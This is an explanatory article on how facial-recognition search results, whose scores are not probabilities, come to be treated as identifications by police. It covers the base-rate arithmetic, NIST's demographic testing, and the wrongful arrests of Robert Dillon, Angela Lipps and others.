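# How advisory facial-recognition matches come to be treated as identifications by police and immigration officers

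## What does a facial-recognition search return, and what does its score mean?

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and calculates how alike they are. Police use it to find out who an unknown person in a picture is, most often in a still from a security camera, and immigration officers use it to find out who is standing in front of them. Early programs measured features that engineers had picked, such as the distances between landmarks on the face, and made too many errors for most government work. In the 2010s developers turned to neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs what distinguishes one face from another, and error rates fell steeply. Searches now run over tens of millions of images, and *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites one database of more than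 70 billion.

Agencies usually call a search result an investigative lead, meaning information that may direct an inquiry but does not by itself establish who someone is. Two safeguards are supposed to follow. In human review, a person compares the unknown face with the software's result before anyone acts on it. Corroboration is evidence, such as a fingerprint or a phone record, that links the matched person to the event independently of the face match. Both safeguards have failed in cases where innocent people went to jail. One suspected reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. How much to trust a match depends on what the software computes and what its score measures.

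### From photograph to candidate list

The software compares a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, with every image in a gallery, a set of stored face images with names attached. This is a one-to-many search, used to find who the person might be. Unlocking a phone is an easier task, a one-to-one comparison, in which the software only has to confirm or reject the identity the person claims.

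The program first finds the face in the probe image, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called a template. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) describes a template as an abstract mathematical representation of facial features. The gallery images were converted in the same way when the agency enrolled them, so the program compares lists of numbers rather than pictures. For each pair, it calculates a similarity score, which measures how alike the two face images are. The highest-scoring gallery images form the candidate list, which the operator sees as a set of faces in rank order.

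The name beside a candidate comes from the record attached to the gallery photograph, and records contain mistakes. Patrick Grother runs face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a June talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), he listed mislabelled records, where one person appears under two identities, among the causes of high scores between supposedly different people.

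An agency can also set a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. A false match is a match between images of two different people, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A miss occurs when the gallery contains a picture of the person being searched for but the system fails to report it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

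NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes two ways to configure a search. For an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, eight in the illustration, whatever their scores, and a person reviews them much like the results of a text search. For automatic identification, it returns only candidates above a set score threshold, which may mean one face or none. Police have historically searched without a threshold, and the resulting lists can be long. Argueta and colleagues note that in the Michigan case that ended in the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the state police had a list of 243 images, and the examiner chose the one that the algorithm had ranked ninth.

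Users can sometimes lower the threshold after a search. Grother describes how this works in software from Clearview AI, a company that lets police pay to search photographs collected from the web. In the example, a first search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, and two candidates appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Both scores are below the original threshold, but each candidate becomes a lead for a person to compare and investigate.

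### Stored images, live cameras and phones

Police and immigration officers use this software in three ways, which differ in who is likely to be in the gallery and how much time anyone has to check the result.

An investigator searching with a stored crime image has a picture of someone who has already left the scene, and its quality depends on what the camera captured. The gallery is large, usually booking or driving-licence photographs, and nobody knows whether the culprit is in it. In principle, the investigator can spend days looking for other evidence before officers approach a suspect.

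A live camera compares every passing face with a watchlist, a much smaller gallery of people whom the police are looking for. After an alert, officers have perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop someone who is walking away. According to NIST, watchlist systems handle tens of thousands of faces a day, almost none of which belong to anyone on the list, so the false alerts fall on bystanders. Shops have also run such systems. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found that the one at the Rite Aid pharmacy chain "generated thousands of false-positive matches", according to the slides.

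In a phone scan, an officer photographs a person during a stop, and an app (Mobile Fortify, in US immigration enforcement) sends the picture to be compared with stored images. The photograph is often better than a security still because the officer stands close and can ask the person to face the lens. But the person is already in front of the officer, and whoever reads the result also decides on the spot what to do about it. NIST considers a search without a threshold appropriate where human reviewers judge the candidates, such as in police investigations after an event. It considers a search with a threshold suited to automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare because people seldom intervene. A phone scan fits neither case well, because an officer at the roadside has no reviewers to judge the candidates and isn't working in the routine conditions of a boarding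 gate.

### The lead and the two legal standards

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which maintains a search system that other agencies in the state also use, says, "Facial recognition results are never matches." It adds that an officer must determine probable cause "through independent means". *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest*, a report by the public-radio station WUWF, quotes these statements in its coverage of a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom the system had flagged as a 93 per cent match for another man.

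Two legal standards limit an American officer's power to detain people. The first, reasonable suspicion, lets an officer briefly hold and question someone without making an arrest. It requires specific facts that suggest a violation, rather than a hunch. The Supreme Court set out this standard in Terry v. Ohio in 1968.

An arrest requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed an offence. This standard is higher than reasonable suspicion and well below the proof needed for a conviction. The Supreme Court has declined to express it as a percentage.

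A face match should count towards either standard only to the extent that it raises the probability that the officer has the right person. A percentage on a screen looks like a direct measure of that probability.

### Why a score of 93 is not a 93 per cent chance of being right

The score is a position on a scale that the developer chose. NIST gives examples of scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 and from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given value can change from one version of a product to the next. A score of 93 on a scale that ends at 100 is easier to mistake for a probability than a score of 6,803, but neither is one. NIST says that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match, or non-match".

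Grother uses two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, to show that scores from different algorithms can't be compared directly. A 2024 algorithm from the supplier Idemia gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both count as strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score so high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but weaker evidence that the photographs show the same person. It was a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score at least that high.

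Some programs also adjust each score based on all the others in the search. As NIST points out, the score then depends on the whole gallery as well as on the two photographs, so the same pair can get different scores in two states' databases. Turning a score into a probability requires knowing how often different people reach that score, how many faces the search covered, and how likely it was before the search that the right person was among them. A vendor cannot know that last likelihood when it designs the scale.

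A search without a threshold also returns candidates every time. If the person in the probe has a picture in the gallery, the list will usually include it. If not, the system returns the same number of faces, choosing the nearest it can find, and all of them are wrong. NIST therefore puts the false positive rate of such a search at 1, or 100%. Dillon's lawyers write in their complaint, quoted by WUWF, that if the actual suspect is missing from the database, "all returned candidates are necessarily incorrect". The operator cannot tell from the length of the list whether the person is in the gallery.

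A wrong face can also closely resemble the one in the probe, especially when the gallery is large. Argueta and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers enlarged the gallery. As the number of people grew, the scores of wrong candidates rose, while the scores of the right person hardly changed. A gallery of a few hundred people may contain nobody who looks much like the man in the probe, but a gallery of tens of millions very probably contains several such people, and the software is built to find them. The effect depends mainly on how many people in the gallery share the sex and demographic group of the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate and leaves the accuracy of searches for women about the same.

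### How often is a reported match the right person?

A match can be unreliable even when the false match rate is small. Suppose, for illustration, that police search a gallery of 10 million people at a threshold where the false match rate is one in a million. The search would return about 10 false matches on average. Current software can reach this false match rate, since Edakoth and colleagues put modern algorithms below one false positive in a million comparisons, with fewer than 1 per cent of true pairs missed, on the kind of images that governments usually collect.

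Now suppose the culprit has a 50 per cent chance of being in the gallery and, if there, a 90 per cent chance of being found. Each search then returns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true matches. The system reports an average of 10.45 matches per search, so about 4 per cent of all matches (0.45 ÷ 10.45) are the culprit.

In general, if p is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, h the chance that the search finds a culprit who is there, N the size of the gallery and f the false match rate, then:

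share of reported matches that are the culprit = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + N × f)

If p stays at 50 per cent and h at 90 per cent, the share changes with the size of the gallery and the false match rate as follows.

| People in the gallery | False match rate 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 million | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 4% | 31% |
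| 100 million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

Gallery size and false match rate enter the formula only as a product, so a gallery ten times as large cancels a tenfold reduction in the false match rate. The chance that the culprit is in the gallery matters much less at this scale. If it were 100 per cent instead of 50, the share in the original example would rise only from 4 to about 8 per cent.

The calculation treats all reported matches alike, but an investigator will look first at the top of the list. When the search finds the culprit, he will usually outscore the lookalikes, so the top candidate is far more likely to be him than the 4 per cent figure for all matches suggests. But in the example the search finds him in only 45 searches out of 100, so the top candidate can't be him more often than that, however well the program ranks. In nearly all the other searches a stranger takes first place,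 because a search that produces ten false matches on average almost never produces none. A better algorithm can raise the 45 only towards 50, because the culprit is in the gallery in only half the searches.

A live camera runs many searches against a small gallery. If a watchlist holds 1,000 people and the false match rate is one in a million, each passer-by has about one chance in a thousand of setting off a false alert. A camera that 30,000 people pass in a day would then produce about 30 false alerts. If three people on the list walk past and the camera catches 90 per cent of them, it would also produce 2.7 true alerts on average, about 8 per cent of the total. The reliability of a match from a phone scan depends heavily on whether the gallery contains a picture of the person being scanned. A gallery of border photographs includes a visitor whom officials photographed at the border. It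 may have no picture of someone who has never crossed the border, and in that case any match is false.

NIST uses the same reasoning to predict false positives. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one wrong name is 1 − (1 − f)^N. In the example that is more than 99.99 per cent; with a gallery of 100,000 it is about 10 per cent. NIST (2022) gives a more general formula, with a separate false match rate for each pairing of demographic groups. For small rates, it reduces to multiplying each rate by the number of people in the group and adding the results.

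Some algorithms do not compare the probe with every gallery image one by one, and NIST finds that some of these hold their false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. The table would overstate false matches for those. An agency with a large gallery can also choose a stricter threshold, and should, since Edakoth and colleagues note that one-to-many searches need higher thresholds than one-to-one comparisons for the same level of security. With a false match rate of one in 100 million, the gallery of 10 million would yield only 0.1 false matches per search, and the share would return to 82 per cent if the search still found the culprit nine times in ten. It may well do so with a sharp frontal photograph, but with a poor one, a stricter threshold excludes the right face along with the wrong ones.

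### What NIST's tests show in 2026

NIST tests developers' algorithms on images it keeps private and publishes rankings of the results. On good photographs the results are excellent. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of biometric systems, announced in August that it had come first in every NIST test on police booking photographs, including the largest, which had a gallery of 12 million identities. It also reported that its errors in the test with visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its previous submission in 2025. This is the company's own account of its results, and a police officer cannot tell from a rank or a relative improvement how often the software is wrong. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a trade-press article, gave an absolute figure for NEC, a miss rate of 0.15 per cent, or three people in 2,000, at a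 set limit on false positives. Algorithms have improved since then.

Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photographs of himself. The ten algorithms in the 2026 edition ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when the search photograph showed him in shadow, with his head tilted 55 degrees up or down, or even in full profile. A few photographs were harder: one returned the portrait first but with a low score, with another only one algorithm found him, at rank 15, and a third left him outside the top 50. By this measure, the best software can handle images that earlier software would have failed on and that many people would find hard.

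Grother even allows that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the person has a picture in the database, that picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate deception and demographic differences. An investigator with an unknown face cannot check beforehand whether the person is in the database. In Grother's own experiment, his picture was always in the database by design. The experiment shows how well the software finds people who are in the database, so it has no bearing on what the software returns from a shadowed picture of someone who is not.

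Searches also fail when the photographs being compared were taken years apart. NIST ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million people photographed on arrival by air, using photographs taken ten or more years apart. Among people who were young teenagers in the gallery photograph and were searched for with a photograph taken ten years later, a Clearview AI algorithm of February 2024 failed to find 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men. Grother reports the best accuracy for people aged between 30 and 60 in the gallery photograph, and much lower miss rates for some other algorithms. An old photograph of a teenager in a police gallery is a weak basis for finding the adult, and when the search misses that person, someone else may be listed first. The software also fails to tell identical twins apart, because their photographs score like two photographs of one person.

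### Differences between demographic groups

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to suit the person in the probe. The same threshold gives different false match rates for different groups. In one NIST chart of one-to-one comparisons using good application photographs, the false match rate is about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 and under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These rates are for one algorithm at one threshold, and each comes from comparing people of the same country, sex and age group.

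To test one-to-many searches, NIST built a gallery of about 350,000 people from border photographs and searched it with about 858,000 visa-style images. It grouped people by sex and by region of birth, as a proxy for ethnicity, and set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery would return a false positive. The results NIST highlights include a rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women, which would mean that roughly four in ten searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery named somebody wrongly. They also include a rate for West African women about 19 times that for European women. But the same table includes an algorithm whose rate for any group is at most three times that for Eastern European women, so the choice of product can matter more than the general state of the technology.

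The gap comes partly from the algorithm and partly from the makeup of the gallery. NIST's gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more chances of resembling someone in it. To correct for this, NIST divides each group's false positive rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery. After the correction, West African women have a false match rate about 4 times that of European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another. With the second algorithm, their rate is 125 times that of European men. NIST warns that the uncorrected figures do not carry over to other galleries. The East Asian and West African travellers in its test also differ from the population of an American booking database.

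A toy example in the same slides shows how the two sources multiply. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and no woman matches a man. Out of 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery, about 200 produce a false match; out of 1,000 such searches for men, about 8 do. Women get 25 times as many false matches as men for the same number of searches, though they make up only a fifth of the gallery. Even when the false match rate in a one-to-one comparison looks too small to worry about, the chance of a false match in a search grows as faces are added to the gallery. NIST makes this point in reply to readers who had responded to its earlier findings with "so what?".

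Across the leading algorithms, NIST finds more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though there are exceptions to each pattern. Misses vary much less between groups. NIST attributes the differences mainly to training, because developers used photographs that were not diverse enough and did not train their programs to equalise false positives. Better cameras would not remove the problem, since false positives arise mainly from anatomical similarity between faces and occur even in pristine images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. NIST proposes testing the system on the people it will actually search and setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. This loses some hits in every other group, and it does not help when police search without a threshold.

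### From the benchmark to a dim, angled frame

NIST's main tests use booking pictures, visa-style portraits and images from border cameras, all taken by an official with the person standing in front of the camera. Grother calls the range of conditions within which face recognition can be expected to work the "capture envelope". It is narrow for head position, which must be within 8 degrees of upright and within 5 degrees of straight ahead, both sideways and up or down. Lighting, sharpness, resolution, expression and anything that covers the face also matter. The still that led to Robert Dillon came from what his lawyer, in WUWF's report, calls "pretty low resolution security camera footage" shot at an angle, with the face in shadow.

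A poor image often produces a low score and therefore a miss, and underexposure of darker skin can make misses more common for some groups than for others. Poor images can also produce false matches. When Grother compares a face of only 32 by 24 pixels with another person's portrait, the score is high. The neural network was not trained on images like this, so the usual relation between threshold and false match rate no longer holds. Turning the head away from the camera also raises the rates of both false matches and misses. An agency that set its threshold for one false match in a million on passport-style pictures cannot assume that rate for a frame from a ceiling camera. A tenfold rise in the false match rate moves every result in the table above one column to the left.

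Critics have faulted NIST for testing on images that are "overly ideal". NIST concedes that it does not have pictures with every possible defect, but replies that false match rates differ between groups even with good portraits. Whether bad photographs widen those differences depends on the algorithm, and NIST considers the question open. The critics are right that miss rates measured on portraits are a poor guide to miss rates on surveillance footage. NIST's reply concerns false matches, and it means that a sharper camera alone would not have protected the people whom the software confuses most.

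The accuracy figure that NIST considers appropriate for police investigations measures how often the right person appears among the top candidates when there is no threshold. It can be calculated only from searches for people who are in the gallery. It does not count false positives, because without a threshold every search for someone who is not in the gallery produces one. An algorithm could therefore score 99.9 per cent and still return only wrong names in a given week, if none of that week's culprits were in the gallery.

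The program the police run may differ from the one NIST tested, because developers send NIST prototypes. In November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*, the agency was preparing a report on the gap between the algorithms it evaluates and the ones in use. Grother lists old algorithms still in service as a separate risk. In his Lennon example, both of the 2014 programs failed on a pair of photographs that both of the newer ones matched easily. A police department with an old contract may have software from the supplier that now tops NIST's table, but in a version so old that the table's results have not applied to it for years.

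## How does a lead become grounds for an arrest?

When the person in a crime photograph has left the scene, American police usually get a warrant before they arrest a suspect. An investigator writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts that point to the suspect, and a judge or magistrate decides whether those facts amount to probable cause. The judge knows only what the investigator has written about the face match. The investigator may know little more, because a department without its own search system sends the picture to another agency and gets a name back.

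The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which the national press reported in June 2020, made this route public. A thief had taken watches from a shop in October 2018, and a security camera had filmed him in poor light, wearing a hat and never looking at the lens. The state police used a still from the film to search a database of about 49 million images, and the examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates, an old licence photograph of Williams. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, represented Williams against the city. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) lists facts that the detective allegedly left out of his warrant request. The search had returned Williams's expired licence photograph but not his current one. Police believed that the thief had robbed other shops too, and a number plate from those thefts had no connection to Williams. The person who picked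 Williams out of a photo lineup had seen the thief only on film. Officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the detective's work "sloppy", and the city later settled.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Robert Dillon's case in Florida began almost four years after Williams's arrest. Most of the detail comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side of a lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach, the sheriff of Jacksonville and two officers. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused, he asked again, and he left after she phoned her mother.

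The next day an officer took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that they showed a computer screen playing the restaurant's security footage, and that police used them for the face search rather than a copy of the video file. Photographing a screen adds glare and loses resolution, and the man's face was already partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A federal forensic-science body advises that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. The lawyers allege that the image fell below the minimum for a reliable search.

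Scott O'Connell, who led the investigation, had few leads. The restaurant manager told him that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell looked through booking photographs and the county's register of sex offenders and found no suspect. On 27 November he sent the pictures of the man to surrounding agencies and asked whether anyone could identify him.

Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office answered by email on 15 December. O'Connell recorded the answer in his notes: "The photos revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon." Dillon was a crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

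The ACLU alleges that Walters did not tell O'Connell that the result was only a lead, how many candidates the program had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the picture was. The lawyers make these allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that they have reason to think them true but cannot yet prove them. The email itself may confirm or contradict them.

It is also unclear which program Walters used. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the first version of the suit, described the Jacksonville office as a user of FACES, a search system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs, and news reports named FACES as the source of the match. The amended complaint doesn't name the program and drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. Each developer sets its own scale, so nobody can tell how strong a score of 93 was without knowing the program.

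### The checks that O'Connell made and the ones he didn't

O'Connell phoned Dillon on the afternoon the email arrived. As Dillon remembers the call, O'Connell said he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced Dillon was the man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose, and he offered to cooperate. He then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach department to ask about the call, and was told it sounded like a hoax by one and a scam by the other. The ACLU alleges that O'Connell never documented the conversation in the investigation file.

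In January 2024 O'Connell ordered a check that could have counted against the match, requesting licence-plate-reader data on Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days before and after it. An analyst found no record of either vehicle anywhere in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. This did not clear Dillon, because plate readers don't cover every road and he could have travelled in someone else's car. But O'Connell would surely have cited a record of Dillon's truck from that night in the affidavit as evidence against him, so the lack of one should have weakened the case at least a little.

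Two days before the analyst replied, the restaurant manager had picked Dillon from a set of six photographs. O'Connell then did not pursue several other leads, according to the complaint. The man in the footage collected a meal without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through the restaurant's app. Dillon's lawyers believe that such an order requires an account linked to a payment method, phone number or email address, and that no officer asked McDonald's for the records. They also believe that O'Connell never checked older footage for earlier visits by the regular customer, which might have shown him more clearly. O'Connell did not request the location history of Dillon's phone or compare Dillon's scar with the face in the footage, and nobody showed the girl any photographs.

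The case record has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell asked for a warrant. By then he had had Dillon's name for seven and a half months. Searching with a stored image in principle leaves time for further inquiry. O'Connell had that time but, according to the ACLU, did not use it.

### What the judge read

In his affidavit, O'Connell repeated the sentence about the 93 per cent match and added that the manager had selected Dillon's photograph. He also described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which presented a candidate from a search as someone a police sergeant had identified.

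According to the ACLU, O'Connell left out the plate check, Dillon's denial and scar, the distance between the two cities, and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. He said the manager had given a description similar to the girl's, but did not mention that she had been busy working and had not seen the whole approach. He also omitted his department's instruction that search results are "strictly investigative leads". A judge signed the warrant on 1 August.

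A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. Dillon spent the night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to raise the bond. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* reports that his attorney had provided evidence that he was at work on the day in question. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year. His lawyers believe his photographs are still in the gallery, where each new search compares them with another unknown face.

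The agencies disagree about who should have stopped this. The Jacksonville Beach police said that they send all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, and that the office decides whether to go ahead. The Pinellas sheriff's office, still a defendant when it answered ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), said its training makes clear that the system is only an investigative tool. It put liability "solely" on any officer who based probable cause on a search result. Both Jacksonville agencies declined to discuss the lawsuit. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, is now a defendant because one of his sergeants sent the result. He had told local reporters that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a facial-recognition hit as probable cause.

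The prosecutors and the judge had a chance to ask what a 93 per cent match meant, but they could not have asked about the plate check if O'Connell did leave it out.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a false card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identity cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. The Fargo police had no facial-recognition software, but police in neighbouring West Fargo had a licence for Clearview AI. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph on one of the false cards through it. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that the software returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps. She lived in Elizabethton, Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, and says she had never been to North Dakota.

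Police in West Fargo, who were investigating a similar theft, declined to charge Lipps because they considered the match insufficient evidence, according to KSJB, a North Dakota radio station relaying the local broadcaster WDAY. They sent the information to Fargo. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), a detective there compared the bank's security footage with Lipps's social-media accounts and driving-licence photograph. PPC Land, a trade-news site that also draws on WDAY, reports that the detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle.

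This comparison gave the detective little new information, since the software had picked Lipps because her face looked like the one on the card. Checking where she had been in April and May would have been far more useful, because it would very probably have distinguished a lookalike in Tennessee from the thief. Her bank records eventually provided that check. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that the police also had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA.

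According to Dave Zibolski, then the Fargo police chief, the Fargo detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run the security-camera pictures through the software as well as the photograph on the false card. A thief can print anybody's photograph on a false card, so even a correct match to the card would not have established who stood at the bank counter.

US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail, as a fugitive from justice, before North Dakota took custody of her. Court records cited by Gulf News indicate that part of her time in Tennessee also involved probation violations for earlier, unrelated conduct, so the false match may not account for all of it. KSJB reports that police first interviewed her a few days before they released her.

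After her lawyer produced the bank records, the detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges. The dismissal was "without prejudice", according to The Jerusalem Post, so prosecutors may bring the charges again. Lipps left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. She says she had lost her home, her car and her belongings by then.

### Fargo's defence

The Fargo police first said that they had used the right safeguards, but in March 2026 Zibolski told a press conference that the department had made mistakes in the investigation and the arrest, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. According to FindLaw, a legal-information site, he also said that the match was not the only evidence behind the warrant, but would not discuss the rest. He said that his department "would not have allowed" the use of the technology. The West Fargo police say that they have had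 "numerous requests" from Fargo to use it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is seeking $10 million. Her lawyers allege that Heck presented the match as a positive identification, never examined her travel or financial records, and overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have.

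The city and Heck deny that he presented Lipps as positively identified, concealed that the result was only a lead, or did no further investigation. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, which relays a local television report of their answer, gives the rest of their defence. They point out that other agencies ran the searches, and say investigators combined facial recognition with other methods. They also plead good faith and qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. They argue that any fault lies with Lipps herself or other parties outside the city's control.

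But the city also admits that its police had no formal written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. It has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of facial-recognition leads. A department that asks a neighbouring one to run searches needs a policy and training as much as the neighbour does, because its own detectives decide what to do with a name the search returns.

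### What goes missing between agencies

Since April 2022, Jacksonville Beach had had a written policy instructing officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search result. O'Connell's own department had therefore given him the general warning, whether or not Walters repeated it. The ACLU objects that the department never explained what such a determination requires, so an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough. This is a lawyer's reading of the policy, but it fits what O'Connell did.

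Labeling every result as a lead would not have been enough, because an investigator who receives a name also needs the probe image, the other candidates and their scores, and the sender's own opinion of the result. If the program returned twenty different people, the full list shows the investigator that at least nineteen of them are wrong. A single name and percentage don't show that the program had alternatives. Fargo police did not know which photograph West Fargo had searched with, and they may not have been told that West Fargo itself thought the match could not support a charge.

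In 2015, detectives at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched FACES, a facial-recognition system, with a poor photograph of a man who had sold an undercover officer $50 worth of crack cocaine. The algorithm gave the match to Willie Allen Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent the officers his photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely perpetrator. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. During Lynch's appeal, detectives conceded that they had never received the photographs of the other candidates. Lynch maintains that the match was false.

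The practice apparently continued after the Dillon case. In March 2026, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested Jalil Richardson on Jacksonville's behalf for car theft. The ACLU alleges that the sheriff's staff had received his photograph as one of several candidates, called it an "85% match", and followed up only with a photo lineup. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away at the time of the theft. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

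### Arrests that follow another route

A search can also find the right face and still lead police to the wrong man. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who copied two photographs from a stranger's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer he took for a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched FACES with the photographs, found the man they showed, and arrested him. A court then ordered him to live apart from his two children. The software had matched his face correctly, so only evidence about who had used the dating account, not a more accurate algorithm, could have protected him.

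A casino's facial-recognition system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him there. Killinger's driving licence met the federal standard for identity documents and gave a different name from the banned man's. The officer suggested that an employee of the state licensing department might have conspired to give Killinger a false licence. A detective who later watched body-camera footage of the banned man saw that he and Killinger were different people, and found no evidence of a conspiracy. According to court records, her superiors ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion.

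Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* adds testimony about how often the casino's system was wrong. The security director estimated that around 10 per cent of alerts were false positives. A former guard said the figure was closer to half during his shifts, and recalled up to a dozen false positives a day with a similarity score of 100 per cent. Neither estimate comes from a controlled test. The officer had a document in his hand that contradicted the alert about Killinger, but he invented an explanation for the document and continued to rely on the match.

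### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

The latest count in the United States is at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University. Her figure was reported in late September 2026 in *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, on the website Attack of the Fanboy. When Dillon sued in June, Reason cited an ACLU estimate of at least 14 since 2019, and his amended complaint a month later put the number of known cases at 15. Each total depends on which cases are included. The supermarket manager's case, for example, was a wrongful arrest that followed a face search but did not involve a false match.

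Cases also come to light slowly. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, arrested in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's case in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. A yearly rise in the total may therefore reflect old arrests that have only recently become public, and the current total leaves out recent arrests not yet reported.

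The best-documented cases are also probably untypical, because the people arrested lived far from the crimes. Dillon lived 300 miles away, Lipps 1,200 and Richardson 400. Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested in 2022 on a Louisiana warrant, had never been to Louisiana. These people could use distance to prove the error. An innocent man who lives ten minutes from the crime scene, was at home alone at the time and has a criminal record would find it much harder, and might accept a plea bargain. Nobody knows how many such people there are, because police would record the crime as solved and no list of errors would include the arrest.

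No one knows how many searches American police have run, either, so the 16 cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. If police had run 100,000 searches since 2019, about one in 6,000 would have led to a known wrongful arrest. If they had run 10 million, the rate would be about one in 600,000. Neither rate would be a good measure of the danger to a person whom the software names, because most searches never lead to an arrest. Measuring that danger would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were mistaken.

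### The case that police make

Police departments across the country praise facial recognition as a way of solving crimes. In the Dillon investigation, the Jacksonville Beach police had film of a man who had approached a child, but for six weeks they had no name for him. A search can restart an inquiry that has run out of leads. If it supplies the right name, police should soon be able to confirm it with ordinary evidence, such as the suspect's phone number on a restaurant order or his car on a nearby street. Wessler, whose organisation is suing over the Dillon arrest, accepts that "sometimes face recognition will get it right". FACES now serves 221 local, state and federal agencies. The 16 known wrongful arrests are few for a country that uses the technology so widely.

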